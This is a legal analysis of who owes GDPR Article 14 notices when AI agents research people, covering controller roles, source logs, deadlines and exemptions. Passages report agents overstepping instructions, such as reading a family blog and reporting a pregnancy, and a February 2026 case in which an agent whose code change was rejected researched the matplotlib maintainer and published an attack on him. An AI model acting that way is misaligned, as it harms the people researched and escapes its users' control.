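Van Mil and Quintais think this result is undesirable because Alice could tell Bob little more than that Google will collect his data and do something with them, and she could not give him a copy. They quote an Advocate General's warning that if everyone is responsible, "no-one will in fact be responsible". They endorse a stricter test by the legal scholar Michèle Finck, under which a controller must have real influence over how the processing works. Choosing a platform or enabling someone else's processing is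 not enough.

Under the Court's case law, the woman in case A is more clearly a controller than Alice, because she typed in the landlord's name and without her there would have been no research. Under Finck's test she would have a good defense, since she has no influence over which pages the agent chooses or what the provider stores. The test would move responsibility from users to providers. It would do the same for a small business that buys a standard agent. This is harder to justify, because the business profits from the dossiers and decides what happens to the people in them. Van Mil and Quintais limit their proposal to private use and leave commercial use to further research.

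### What the Spanish and British authorities say

The AEPD's guidance treats an agent as a means of processing, so using one does not change who the controller is. To identify the other parties' roles, it suggests asking what relationship the controller would have with each if a person did the work. If an agent fetches an employee's bill from a car-hire firm, the employer and the firm are separate controllers, as they would be if a secretary had phoned for the bill. An outside service that receives personal data to carry out part of the task is a processor. A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is also a processor, to the extent that it handles the data as part of the customer's processing.

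That last condition excludes what the supplier does for its own purposes, such as retraining language models or security, which are the AEPD's examples. Such uses may be lawful, but the customer has to check for them, document where the data go and identify the role of every party that receives the data. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility to the user, or to human supervision, as a threat posed by agents.

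Its comparison with human work is a good starting point, but it doesn't always give a single answer. The employer in case B could have hired a research firm to look up the applicants, and that firm might have been a processor or a controller, depending on how much the employer specified.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, is less specific about roles. The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that organizations remain responsible even if they try to blame the agent for errors. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they still decide whether to use it and how much risk to accept. The ICO considers it essential to identify "one or more data controllers" but does not say whether that means the developer, the deployer or both. It thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to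 govern an agent on their own, and it expects suppliers to do part of that work before selling the product.

### Who owes the notice in five set-ups

| Set-up | Who picks the target | Who picks the sources | Who stores the data | Who decides on later uses | Who owes the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer with a hosted assistant | User | Agent, within the provider's limits | Provider | User for the report, provider for training and logs | Provider for its own uses and arguably for the research; the user is usually exempt |
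| Employee with the employer's agent | Employee, on the employer's behalf | Agent, within the employer's settings | Employer and provider | Employer | Employer |
| Employee with a personal account | Employee, on the employer's behalf | Agent, within the provider's limits | Provider, in the employee's account | Employer for the work, provider for its own uses | Employer, and provider for its own uses |
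| Firm selling ready-made profiles | Seller | Seller | Seller, then customer | Each for itself | Seller and customer, separately |
| Individual with open-source software | User | Agent, within the user's settings | User | User | User, unless exempt |

### A consumer with a hosted assistant

In Case A, no one has to give notice if the woman is exempt and the provider is only a processor. Whether the provider is only a processor depends on its conduct, whatever its terms of service call it.

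The gap closes first when the provider uses the chats for its own purposes, such as training its next model or improving the product. The woman did not ask for this, and the provider decides on it for its own benefit. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing company that becomes a controller when it uses a client's customer database to develop its own business. The agent provider would likewise be a controller for the training and would owe the landlord a notice about it, unless an exemption from Article 14 applied. That notice would cover only the training, so it would tell him that his name appears in a data set but not that a prospective tenant looked into his disputes.

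It is harder to say who is the controller for the research itself. The best argument that it is the provider comes from the EDPB's example of a taxi company with an online booking platform. The company receives passengers' names from business customers, but it is a controller because it designed the platform without the customers' instructions and decides which data to collect and how long to keep them. A general-purpose assistant resembles this platform, since the provider designed it for millions of users, and the woman has no say in how it searches or, often, in how long it keeps the results.

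The best argument on the other side is the EDPB's treatment of e-mail. The sender is normally the controller of the personal data in a message, and a provider that only transmits it is not. The woman's questions about the landlord are rather like the text of an e-mail. But an e-mail provider adds nothing to the message, whereas the assistant collects information about the landlord that the woman did not have. The subscription fee does not settle the question, because the EDPB does not count a mere commercial benefit as a purpose of one's own.

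Calling the provider a processor also raises a formal difficulty. A processor works for a controller under a binding written contract that governs the processing. An ordinary consumer has usually just accepted the provider's terms, and has no duty under the GDPR to conclude such a contract. Recital 18 assumes that an exempt person can use a processor, so the provider could still be one, but the role is an awkward fit for a company that serves private users on terms it wrote alone. The EDPB's statement on smart glasses also weakens the provider's claim to be a mere processor.

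The gap therefore exists only for a provider that runs the search, returns the answer, keeps nothing except what the user chooses to save, and uses none of the data for its own purposes. The more a provider limits its own use of the data, the less likely the landlord is to hear from anyone. He also has less to fear from that provider, but the woman still has the report about him.

### An employee with the employer's agent

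In case B, the controller is the engineering company, not the recruiter. The EDPB presumes that an organization controls what its employees do with personal data in the course of its activities, even if a department acts with considerable independence. The company decided on the purpose, which is to fill a vacancy, and on nearly all the essential means. It had all 200 applicants researched, shows the results to two managers and keeps them in its recruitment system. The sales firm in case C is the controller of its list for the same reasons.

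The agent provider is a processor if its contract limits it to following the employer's instructions and it does so. It owes the applicants no notice, but it must help the employer answer their requests, which requires the source log. Other companies the provider uses, such as a search engine or the model's developer, are sub-processors if they handle applicants' data on the employer's behalf, and the provider needs the employer's written authorization to use them. If the employer gives a general authorization, the provider announces changes, which count as approved if the employer doesn't object. An employer that doesn't read these announcements may omit some recipients from its notice.

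The provider's role changes if it brings in its own data. The EDPB describes a recruitment service that looks for candidates both among the CVs its client has received and in its own database. The two companies are joint controllers for the matching, because neither could do it in this form without the other. The service is the sole controller for its database, and the client is the sole controller for the interviews and later steps. A provider that compares the 200 applicants with profiles from earlier searches would be in much the same position.

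### An employee with a personal account

If the recruiter finds the company's agent slow and uses a private subscription instead, the company still owes the notice because the recruiter is working on its vacancy, even though it neither bought nor approved the tool. The recruiter can't rely on the household exemption either, because the research is clearly connected to their job.

When a recruiter uses their own account, the company may not know about it. The prompts, reports and log stay in that account, on consumer terms that may allow the provider to train on them. The company has no contract making the provider its processor, and it cannot tell applicants where the information came from unless the recruiter hands over the log. The EDPB expects employers to take measures such as training and informing their staff. A rule that recruiters may research applicants only with the company's agent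 takes less work than reconstructing 200 searches later.

If the recruiter used the company's agent to look up a new neighbor for purely personal reasons, the employer would not normally be the controller of that search, because the EDPB makes an exception for staff who unlawfully use data for their own purposes. The search might also qualify as private use. The employer would still be responsible for any copy of the results that it kept in its logs.

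### A firm that sells ready-made profiles

Instead of running an agent, the sales firm in case C could buy its 50,000 entries from a company that compiles profiles in advance. The seller decides whom to include and what to collect before it has a buyer, so it is a controller and must notify everyone on the list. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a market research agency gathers data by its own methods and then answers a client's question with statistics. That client has no duties because it receives only anonymous figures. The sales firm receives names and job titles and decides to use them for its own marketing, so it is also a controller, and each person on the list should receive a notice from both companies.

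The answer is less clear when the seller compiles profiles to order. If it follows the customer's detailed instructions and does not use the results itself, it is a processor, and only the customer must give notice. If it keeps the profiles to resell them, it is a controller. A seller that contributes its own database to a customer's search falls between these two cases and may be a joint controller, like the recruitment service. Customers have reason to ask which of these applies, because a seller that considers itself a processor will not notify anyone.

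A seller must give notice even if the buyer is a private individual. If the woman in case A bought a finished profile of the landlord, she would probably be exempt, but the seller would still owe him a notice. A hosted assistant may leave no one with a duty to give notice, but that does not happen here because the seller has its own reasons for holding the data.

### An individual with open-source software

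Open-source agents let a person run the research without an agent provider. The user downloads the program, chooses the model, decides which sites it may visit and keeps the results on a home computer. The developers do not handle the landlord's data and gain nothing from the search. Under the Court's case law, they do not become controllers just by making a tool available. They would have to influence the processing for purposes of their own, as Facebook did with its Like button.

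If the user's purpose is private, nobody owes a notice for the research itself. This is the clearest example of the gap, and it would remain even if the courts treated every agent provider as a controller. It is less common than it may appear, because most agents use outside services even when the program itself runs locally. The AEPD observes that only an agent that runs entirely locally raises no further questions about other parties' roles. A search engine that the agent queries is a controller of its own index, as Google was in *Google Spain*, and the company that runs a remote model may keep the prompts for its own purposes.

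If the purpose is not private, running the agent without a provider is a disadvantage for the user. A freelance recruiter who does so chooses the target, the sources, the storage and any later use, and is therefore the only controller, with no provider to share the work or supply a log.

### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

*PrivacyPeek* found that agents regularly collect more than the task requires. The ICO expects that more capable agents may seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or use it in ways the developers did not foresee. The AEPD warns that an agent might enter into contracts or give consent in its user's name, for instance in exchange for access to a news site.

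Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that goes beyond its instructions and determines the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. The rule applies to people and organizations, not to agents, so when an agent goes beyond its instructions, the question is whether that counts as the provider's decision.

Suppose the recruiter in case B tells the agent to look only at professional networks, but it opens an applicant's family blog and reports that she is pregnant. Nobody at the provider decided to do this, the provider gained nothing from it, and the information went to the employer in answer to the employer's question. The employer should therefore remain the controller and owe the applicant a notice that also covers the blog. The employer may have a claim against the provider for a product that did not follow instructions.

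If an employer excludes family blogs and the agent collects data from them anyway, the provider's failure looks like a breach of its duties as a processor and does not make it a second controller, unless it uses the extra data for itself. The EDPB's test requires a controller to determine both purposes and means, and designing a product badly is different from having a purpose. There is a reasonable argument for treating the provider as a controller, because the employer did not choose these data and only the provider could have built an agent that respected the limit. That argument is stronger if the provider knew that its agent often ignored such limits and sold it anyway.

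The case is harder when the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. In February 2026, an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking him.

Suppose the same thing happened in the EU, and the person running the agent had asked it only to contribute code. That person could not rely on the household exemption, which under *Lindqvist* does not cover publication on the open internet. It is less clear whether that person determined the purpose of the research. Taken literally, the definition of a controller might fit nobody, because only the software chose the target and the aim. The Court is unlikely to accept that result, since it interprets the concept broadly to protect data subjects effectively and completely.

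The person running the agent is the most plausible controller, because they gave it internet access and the ability to publish, and left it to decide how to proceed. The religious community in *Jehovan todistajat* could be a controller even though it had not ordered any particular note. However, it knew in general that its members were collecting data, whereas someone who runs a coding agent may honestly not expect it to investigate the people who review its code. That excuse has become less convincing since the attack on Shambaugh.

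After *Russmedia*, the website that hosts such an article may also have to give the notice, because the article reaches the public through it. But *Russmedia* concerned an online marketplace that had its own commercial use for the advertisements, so a host that only stores a page for its author has a better defense.

Shambaugh could discover the article without a notice because it was public. But an Article 14 notice must also identify the controller, and someone targeted by an agent using an assumed name may have no other way to learn who is behind the agent.

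### How joint controllers divide the duty to inform

Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree openly on who will carry out each duty, including the duty to inform people under Articles 13 and 14. The GDPR does not prescribe the form of the agreement, but the EDPB recommends a binding contract and a record of why the parties divided the duties as they did. They need not divide the duties equally, but the division must match what each party actually does.

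Suppose the agent provider in case B also matches the applicants against its own database and so becomes a joint controller. The company already e-mails the applicants, so it should send the notice. The provider knows which pages the agent opened, so it should supply the list of sources. The provider is the sole controller of its own database, so it must handle notice to the people in it separately.

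The agreement may stay confidential, but the applicants must be able to learn its essence. The EDPB recommends stating which party is responsible for each item of information that the GDPR requires, and the notice can include this. The parties may also name a single contact point, but applicants and supervisory authorities can still turn to either company.

A company therefore cannot escape the duty by assigning it to the provider. If the provider sends nothing, the applicants still lack the information that both controllers owed them. Joint controllers can each be liable for all the damage that unlawful processing causes, as van Mil and Quintais explain, and whoever pays can recover the other's share afterwards. An employer that leaves the notices to its provider should at least ask for proof that they were sent.

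Many users have no power to negotiate such an agreement. The EDPB acknowledges that one party's stronger influence can make agreement difficult, but holds that this excuses neither party. A small recruitment agency that cannot get a large provider to agree on who will inform the applicants has to inform them itself or find another provider.

Private users who lose the household exemption would face the same problem. If the woman in case A posted her report online and the provider were a joint controller of the research, Article 26 would require her and the provider to make an arrangement. In practice only the provider could write it, as part of its standard terms. She could send the notice to the landlord's address from the listing, but she would need the provider to give her a complete list of the pages the agent used.

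## What the notice must say and when it is due

The notice must include about a dozen items, listed in Article 14(1) and (2) of the GDPR. They cover who the controller is, why it has the data, what kinds of data it holds and where they came from, who else receives them, how long it keeps them and what the person can do about it. The GDPR describes the items in Article 14(2) as information needed for fair and transparent processing, and the CNIL interprets this as giving controllers some discretion, for instance on storage periods. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), which the EDPB has endorsed, treat every item in both paragraphs as equally important and compulsory. A controller that includes every item satisfies both interpretations.

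The notice starts with the controller's name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer and EU representative if it has them. In case B it names the engineering company, because an applicant would not know whom to write to from the AI product's name alone.

### Purpose and legal basis

A task such as "find out what you can about her" describes an activity for a research agent but no purpose, which is the decision the user wants to make with the result. The Working Party rejects the phrase "We may use your personal data for research purposes" because it doesn't specify the kind of research. It also advises against words such as "may" and "might". "We searched the web to decide whom to invite for interview" would be specific enough. A controller that cannot state its purpose this way has a problem with the collection itself, because the GDPR allows collection only for specified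 purposes.

The ICO sees a risk that organizations will define their agents' purposes broadly enough to cover anything the agents might do. One safeguard is to write the purpose first and copy it into the agent's instructions. If the agent in case B then reports on an applicant's politics, the company can see that this is unrelated to the purpose. It should delete the passage rather than widen the notice.

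The notice must also give the legal basis. Companies like those in cases B and C will usually rely on their legitimate interests, and must then name the specific interest. In *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, a guide to Article 14, the German lawyer Thomas Helbing reads the Court of Justice's *Mousse* judgment (C-394/23, January 2025) to mean that a controller that fails to name its interest cannot rely on it. Yet he also thinks that a missing Article 14 notice does not normally make the collection unlawful, because the notice may come after the collection. These views are hard to reconcile, but a company can avoid the question by naming its interest in the notice.

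### Categories of data, including the agent's conclusions

According to Helbing, the notice must tell an applicant which abilities or characteristics the employer looked into, or which of his statements it checked, not just that it "obtained information" about him. The more sensitive the data, the more precise the description must be.

The Working Party says a controller that intends to infer new data about people must tell them so and name the categories of inferred data. For a profile like the one IcebergExplorer compiled from café posts, the notice would have to list an estimate of wealth and a travel pattern. Calling the data "publicly available information" would be misleading, because nobody had published the volunteer's wealth or commute. Where an agent might infer health, religion or other specially protected data, the ICO expects organizations to tell people that it might.

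A company cannot reliably write this item before the run, because it does not know what the agent will find. It also cannot send all 200 applicants one list of everything the agent found about any of them, because the list would be false for most of them. It has to take the categories for each notice from that applicant's finished page.

Article 14 only requires the notice to describe the data by category. An applicant would learn that the company holds an estimate of how long she would stay, but would have to request a copy to see that the estimate was eight months. If the dossier is one page long, the company could attach it to the notice after removing other people's details. That takes less work than describing it and lets her see at once whether the agent has confused her with somebody else.

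### Recipients and transfers

The Working Party counts processors as recipients. In an agent run, the recipients therefore include the agent provider, the company that runs the model, the search company and any cloud host. A website may also be a recipient if the agent types the person's name into its search box.

The controller may name the recipients or give their categories, but the Working Party says fairness generally means naming them, so that people know exactly who has their data. A controller that chooses categories should state what kind of company each recipient is, its sector and its location, because a label like "service providers" is too vague. If data go outside the EU, the notice should normally name the country and the legal mechanism for the transfer, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, and say where to find a copy.

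### The source, and the log behind it

Knowing the source lets a person correct a mistake where it started. If the news story about the landlord's deposit dispute in case A is wrong, he needs to know which newspaper published it so that he can ask for a correction. Otherwise the next agent will find the same mistake.

Recital 61 of the GDPR allows a controller to give general information about where the data came from when it cannot give the origin because it used various sources. The Working Party limits this to data that nobody can trace to a particular source, so a controller that can trace the data must name the source, even if it used many sources and tracing them is slow. The CNIL lets a developer that scrapes a very large number of sites to train a model give only categories of sites or a few typical names. A dossier on one person may draw on only a few dozen pages, in which case the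 CNIL's reason for accepting general information does not apply.

The CNIL and the EDPB both recommend giving the addresses of scraped pages and the date or period of collection, though the CNIL says that the duty to inform does not require this. For a dossier, the address is often the only useful way to identify a source, since "a discussion forum" would not help the landlord find the post. Helbing would also have the notice explain means of collection that create particular risks, such as complex statistical analysis of public posts. By that reasoning, the notice should state that an AI agent did the research.

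The controller can do all this only if the software keeps a source log while it runs. The entries for one applicant in case B might look like this:

| Time on March 1, 2027 | Page or service | What the agent took | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Search company, query with name and last employer | Nine snippets, six of them dropped | Choice of pages |
| 10:03 | Former employer's staff page (full address) | Job title and dates | Employment history |
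| 10:05 | Conference program (full address) | Title of a talk | "Strengths" |
| 10:06 | Profile on a professional network (full address) | Three jobs in four years | "Doubts" and estimated length of stay |

The last column links the agent's conclusions to the pages they are based on, so the company can give a source for the estimate as well as for the job titles. The first row records a recipient. The time of each entry shows when the company obtained the data, which is when the deadline starts.

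The program that fetches the pages should write the log. If the company asks the model afterwards where it found something, the model may invent a plausible page, and the notice would then send the applicant to the wrong website. Someone should still check a sample of the log entries, because the model matches each fact to a page. The ICO warns that it is much harder to work out what data a system used when it is made of several specialized agents, so the log has to cover every agent. It should record only the item taken, not the whole page, to avoid storing even more about bystanders.

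### Storage, rights and automated decisions

The Working Party does not accept a statement that the controller will keep data for as long as its legitimate purposes require. People must be able to work out how long their own data will be kept, and if the period differs between categories of data, the notice should give each one. In case B, the dossier, the provider's copy of the prompts and the source log may all have different deletion dates.

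The notice must list the person's rights, briefly explain how to use them and mention the right to complain to a supervisory authority. The controller must present the right to object clearly and separately from other information, at the latest in its first communication with the person. If the processing is based on consent, which is unlikely when the person doesn't know about it, the notice must also mention the right to withdraw that consent.

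Article 14(2)(g) also requires the notice to explain decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Case B involves no such decision if two managers really choose whom to interview. If the company rejects the hundred lowest-ranked applicants before anyone reads their pages, it has to explain the logic and consequences of that decision. The Working Party thinks people should learn about the consequences of profiling in either case.

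### Data from the person and data from elsewhere

The deadline depends on whether Article 13 or Article 14 applies. In two recent cases, the Court of Justice clarified when each one does.

In *Másdi* (C-169/23), a Budapest government office gave a man a COVID-19 vaccination certificate, and he complained that it had not told him enough about how it used his data. The office relied on Article 14(5)(c), which lifts the duty to notify when a law expressly requires the controller to obtain the data and protects the person's interests. A Budapest court held that this exemption could not cover the certificate's serial number and QR code, because the office had generated them itself. Advocate General Medina (2024) disagreed, arguing that a controller can obtain data by generating them. The Court of Justice agreed with her in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *CJEU publishes judgment on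 right to information*.

The office was therefore exempt, but the same reading widens the duty for everyone who is not, so the notice should include an agent's conclusions.

The second case, *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (C-422/24), concerned ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport who wore body cameras. The cameras recorded continuously and overwrote the footage after a minute or two unless the inspector pressed a button. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the operator 16 million kronor, including 4 million for failing to inform passengers (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). The operator argued that Article 14, with its later deadlines, applied because it had collected the footage indirectly.

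In December 2025 the Court decided that Article 13 applied. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025), data from observing a person come directly from that person, even if she does nothing and does not know she is being observed. Collection is indirect when the controller has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from another source. The Court was concerned that applying Article 14 to the cameras would permit hidden surveillance, because the operator could film people first and tell them later.

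A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026) reports that Article 14 covers both the data a controller gets from others and the data it generates from that material. This leaves open which article applies in case B if the agent bases its doubts about an applicant only on her CV. The CV came from her, which suggests that Article 13 applies and that the company should have told her about the analysis when she applied. Most of the agent's conclusions will draw on both the CV and web pages, and the company can avoid sorting them by telling applicants about both sources in the application form.

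According to Helbing, Article 14 covers public posts even when people wrote them about themselves. Nonnemann, in *CJEU says observed personal data is collected directly from the data subject*, says collection is direct only if no intermediary, such as another controller, stands between the data subject and the controller collecting the data. A social network is such an intermediary.

The argument for Article 14 is weaker when an agent checks a former partner's accounts every morning and notes when she is online. This is monitoring in the ordinary sense, and the Court's concern about hidden surveillance applies well to it. If Article 13 applied, the person running the agent would have to inform her at the moment it collects the data and could not plead disproportionate effort. But the agent still gets the information through the network, so Article 14 is more likely to apply until a court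 extends the Stockholm ruling.

When an agent messages or interviews the person, the answers come directly from her, so Article 13 applies. The agent must give her the required information when it asks its questions, and a chat window can show the main points first with a link to the rest. The message is also the first communication with her, so if the agent used a dossier to prepare its questions, the Article 14 notice is due no later than that message. If the agent questions her former boss instead, it collects data about her indirectly, so she must receive an Article 14 notice. The boss must receive an Article 13 notice for what he reveals about himself.

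### Three deadlines

For indirect collection, Article 14(3) sets three limits, and the earliest one applies:

- The controller must give notice within a reasonable period after obtaining the data, and within one month at most.
- If it will use the data to communicate with the person, it must give notice by the first communication.
- If it plans to disclose the data to another recipient, it must give notice by the first disclosure.

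Contacting people or disclosing their data later than a month after collection never extends the one-month deadline. The sales firm in case C therefore cannot wait until it sends people an offer ten months later. It must notify everyone on the list within a month of collecting their data. If it sends someone an offer sooner, it must notify them by then. Helbing thinks that controllers that collect large volumes of data online and deliberately include contact details must arrange to inform people immediately after collection. He also thinks that anyone who intends to publish the data must inform the person beforehand and leave them time to react. This would apply if the woman in case A decided to post her report on the landlord.

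Suppose that in case B the agent researches all 200 applicants on March 1, 2027. On March 4 the company sends five of the pages to an outside assessor. On March 8 it invites 15 other applicants to an interview. The remaining 180 hear nothing until the company rejects them on April 12.

| Applicants | Event that sets the limit | Notice due by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 whose pages go to the assessor | First disclosure | March 4 |
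| 15 invited to interview | First communication | March 8 |
| 180 rejected on April 12 | One month after collection | April 1 |

The deadline for notifying the 15 is open to some argument. The company took their e-mail addresses from their CVs, so one could say that it did not use the agent's data to communicate with them. But the data helped to decide who received an invitation, and Helbing treats the first contact as the latest time for notice when a controller uses such data to prepare a decision on an application.

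A stricter reading would move every date in the table to March 1. The Working Party counts processors as recipients, so the agent arguably discloses data minutes into the run, when it puts a fact from one page into its next search query. But then almost every company with an outside data host would owe notice at once, and the one-month period would hardly ever matter. Helbing describes the limit as applying to disclosure to third parties, which would exclude processors. His reading makes more sense of the rule, but the wording of Article 14(3)(c) does not clearly support it.

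Authorities and practitioners also disagree about how much of the month a controller may use. The Working Party wants people to have the information well before the limits, and requires the controller to justify its timing. Helbing finds no general duty in Article 14 to inform people before processing starts, but advises doing so when the processing is surprising or interferes with their rights. Research on job applicants fits that description, so the company should announce the search in the job advertisement or application form, stating its purpose and the kinds of site the agent will visit. Afterwards, it should send each applicant a list of the pages the agent actually visited. The advance notice will be accurate only if the agent visits no other kinds of site.

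### New purposes and repeated searches

Under Article 14(4), a controller that wants to use the data for another purpose must inform the person before it starts. It must describe the new purpose and, according to the Working Party, normally give all the applicable items in Article 14(2) again. The Working Party also wants a reasonable interval between the notice and the new use, with a longer interval for more intrusive or less expected uses. It recommends explaining why the new purpose is compatible with the old one, or offering the explanation on request.

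The company in case B might want to keep the rejected applicants' pages for future vacancies, or give the successful applicant's page to her new supervisor as a basis for her first appraisal. Both are new purposes, and the appraisal is the more surprising one. Giving notice would not make either use lawful if it is incompatible with the purpose for which the pages were compiled.

Scheduled searches are harder because Article 14 has no rule for them. Each run obtains new data, so the duty to notify arises each time, but Article 14(5)(a) lifts it to the extent that the person already has the information. If the first notice states that the agent will search the same sites every month until June for the same purpose, later runs need no further notice while that remains true. When a run adds a new source, a new kind of data or a new recipient, the controller must supply the missing information.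 To rely on the exemption, the controller needs to record what it told each person and when, and compare each run's log with the last notice, which software can do.

The controller should tell people about important changes, such as new kinds of recipient, well before they take effect. The Working Party considers it unfair merely to tell people to check a web page for updates. It also suggests that controllers consider sending reminders, since people forget old notices. For a search that runs for years, an annual reminder would be sensible. In case C, people added to the list by a later run have not yet been notified, so each is owed a full notice with a new one-month limit.

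### A model notice for case B

The notice below is for one of the 15 applicants invited to interview. The company sends it on March 2, 2027, the day after the search, and attaches the list of pages from the source log. The names are invented.

| Text of the notice | Comment |
|---|---|
| **We searched the web for information about you.** You applied to Example Engineering, 1 Sample Street, Dublin, for the post of design engineer. On March 1, 2027 we used an AI agent to research your professional background. Our data protection officer, Ann Sample, is at the same address. | The heading gives the surprising fact first. The notice names the controller and the means of collection. |
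| We did this to decide whom to invite for interview. We rely on our legitimate interest in checking applicants' experience and qualifications. Ask us if you want to know how we weighed this against your interests. | Purpose, legal basis and the specific interest. The Working Party expects people to be able to obtain the balancing test on request. |
| We hold your employment history and the titles of your conference talks. We also hold conclusions that the agent drew: your strengths, doubts about your application and an estimate of how long you would stay. The page is attached. Please tell us about any mistakes. | The notice separates facts from inferences. Attaching the page goes beyond Article 14. |
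| The information comes from public web pages. The attached list gives each address, the date we opened it and what we took from it. | The general description covers the public nature of the sources, and the log supplies the rest. |
| Two of our managers will read the page and decide whom to invite. The agent does not decide. | This sentence must be true in practice. If the managers only confirm a ranking, the company has to explain the automated decision. |
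| Sample AI, Ireland, ran the agent for us. It sent your name and last employer to Sample Search in the United States under the European Commission's standard contract clauses. We will send you a copy on request. | Named recipients, the country and the transfer mechanism. |
| Sample AI deletes its copy on March 31, 2027. We delete ours, including the list of pages, on September 30, 2027. | Dates that the applicant can check, with separate periods for separate copies. |
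| **You can object to this research at any time.** Write to Ann Sample and give your reasons. | The right to object stands apart from the other rights. |
| You can also ask us for a copy of your data, or ask us to correct, delete or restrict the use of them. You can complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission or to the authority where you live or work. | Data portability is missing because it does not apply to web research based on legitimate interests. |

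The wording would need to change for an applicant with a different log. For the applicant whose pregnancy the agent found on a family blog, the company would have to add health and family circumstances to the categories listed in the notice, even if it deleted the passage the same day.

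## When individual notice would take disproportionate effort

A company that owes people a notice under Article 14 does not always have to send one. Article 14(5) of the GDPR lifts the duty on these grounds:

- The person already has the information.
- Notice is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would defeat the purpose of the processing.
- EU or national law expressly requires the controller to obtain or disclose the data, and protects the person's interests.
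- Professional secrecy obliges the controller to keep the data confidential.

The exemption for legal requirements covered the vaccination certificates in *Másdi*, but it rarely helps a company that researches people by choice. The exemptions for secrecy and for cases where notice would defeat the purpose of collecting the data mostly concern investigations. A recruiter or a sales team is more likely to argue that people already know, or that notifying everyone would be too much work. The Article 29 Working Party says controllers should interpret all the exemptions narrowly.

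### When the person already has the information

As with scheduled searches, this exemption covers only the items that the person already has. The Working Party gives an example about Article 13, which has the same exemption. A customer of an e-mail service receives all the required information when she signs up. Six months later, she gives the company her telephone number to use its messaging feature. The company must now tell her why it wants the number, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. It may leave out its contact details and her rights, because she already has that information and it has not changed. The Working Party would still prefer the company to send everything again and mark what is new, since the new feature may make her want to use a right she has forgotten.

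The employer in case B can use the exemption in the same way. If its application form gave the company's name, the purpose of the web search and the applicants' rights, the notice after the search only needs to cover the remaining items, mainly the pages the agent opened and the conclusions it drew.

The employer cannot rely on applicants' general awareness that employers search the web, because applicants can know this without knowing which sites the agent visited or that it estimated how long they would stay in the job. The same applies to posts an applicant wrote herself, because she doesn't know who collected them or why.

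### Impossible or merely difficult

The Working Party treats impossibility as all or nothing, and expects that very few controllers can prove it. In its example, a company checks a new subscriber's credit record and then finds that it cannot contact him, because he lives abroad, the public registries have no address or telephone number for him, and he gave either no e-mail address or an invalid one. Notice was still not impossible, because the company could have announced the credit check on its website before he registered.

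The same reasoning applies to an agent's research whenever people approach the controller first, as job applicants do, because the controller can tell them before the search starts. The landlord in case A and the 50,000 people in case C do not approach the controller first, so it has no such opportunity.

A controller that could not give notice must do so immediately once the obstacle disappears. If the sales firm in case C could not reach someone in January but finds their e-mail address in May, it must notify them in May.

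### Weighing effort against effect

Notifying people individually may be possible but still take disproportionate effort. To rely on this ground, a controller must compare the effort of informing people with the effect on them if they never find out. The Working Party expects the controller to document this assessment. Recital 62 of the GDPR lists three factors to consider: the number of data subjects, the age of the data and any safeguards the controller has adopted.

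The Working Party gives two examples in which the exemption applies. In the first, a large hospital asks every patient to name two next of kin, and informing everyone named each day would take disproportionate effort. In the second, historians tracing family names obtain a 50-year-old dataset on 20,000 people with no contact details, and they do not have to find each person.

The hospital's forms presumably include a way to reach the relatives, so the Working Party does not treat having contact details as decisive. The deciding factor seems to be how little is at stake for the relatives, since the hospital will probably use their details only to call them if something happens to the patient. A dossier that affects whether someone gets a job matters much more to that person and justifies much more effort to notify them.

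The number of people is hard to weigh because each additional person adds to both sides of the comparison. Notifying twice as many people costs about twice as much, but skipping the notice also leaves twice as many uninformed. The number therefore matters most when reaching each person takes individual work, or when the total cost would be more than the controller could pay.

The age of the data matters because people move, change their names and die. But if an agent finds a post from 2009 about someone whose current e-mail address is on her CV, the post's age does not make her harder to reach. It may even be a reason to tell her, since she has probably forgotten the post.

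Safeguards reduce the effect on people who are not notified. The Working Party mentions replacing names with codes, collecting less data, deleting it sooner and keeping it secure. Replacing names with codes is of little use for a dossier, which has to identify its subject, but the controller can delete the dossier quickly, which helps. A controller that uses the exemption must take measures to protect people, and these must always include a public notice.

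The effort must also arise because the data came from somewhere other than the data subject. Since Article 13 lacks this exemption, the Working Party concludes that difficulties a controller would face anyway do not count. An employer too short-staffed to e-mail its own applicants cannot use the exemption.

### The EDPB's draft on web scraping

The EDPB applied this test to scraped data in its draft guidelines of July 2026, which cover private organizations that scrape the web to train generative AI. It accepts that identifying and informing people in very large collections is often impracticable and sometimes objectively impossible. A developer may therefore be exempt from telling them individually, depending on how it designs the processing. But controllers should not rely on the exemption routinely unless they process data for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical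 research, or for statistics.

The controller must assess proportionality for the dataset as a whole, not for each piece of personal data. A developer therefore asks whether informing everyone in the collection would be disproportionate, and need not ask whether one forum post about one person justifies an e-mail to that person.

In the EDPB's Example 2, a developer collects a very large volume of text from social media and discussion forums, going back 20 years. The data contain no direct identifiers, and the developer has no link to the thousands or millions of people who may appear in them. The developer may publish a notice on its website instead of notifying each person. It also takes protective measures, such as excluding pages that directly identify people.

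In Example 3, a provider adapts a model using two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people who share a specialist jargon. The data include their full names, e-mail addresses and participant numbers. The provider must notify each member.

The EDPB does not set a threshold at 5,000 people. The provider in Example 3 has recent data on named people and the means to contact them. The developer in Example 2 lacks those means, partly because it chose to exclude pages that would have identified people. It qualifies for the exemption because that choice made the data less dangerous.

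These guidelines do not cover agents that research named people, so applying them to cases B and C is an argument by analogy. They also leave out data brokers that scrape without training models themselves. But the test comes from Article 14(5)(b) and recital 62, which apply to every controller, and the EDPB's reasoning on the balance does not depend on the data being used for training.

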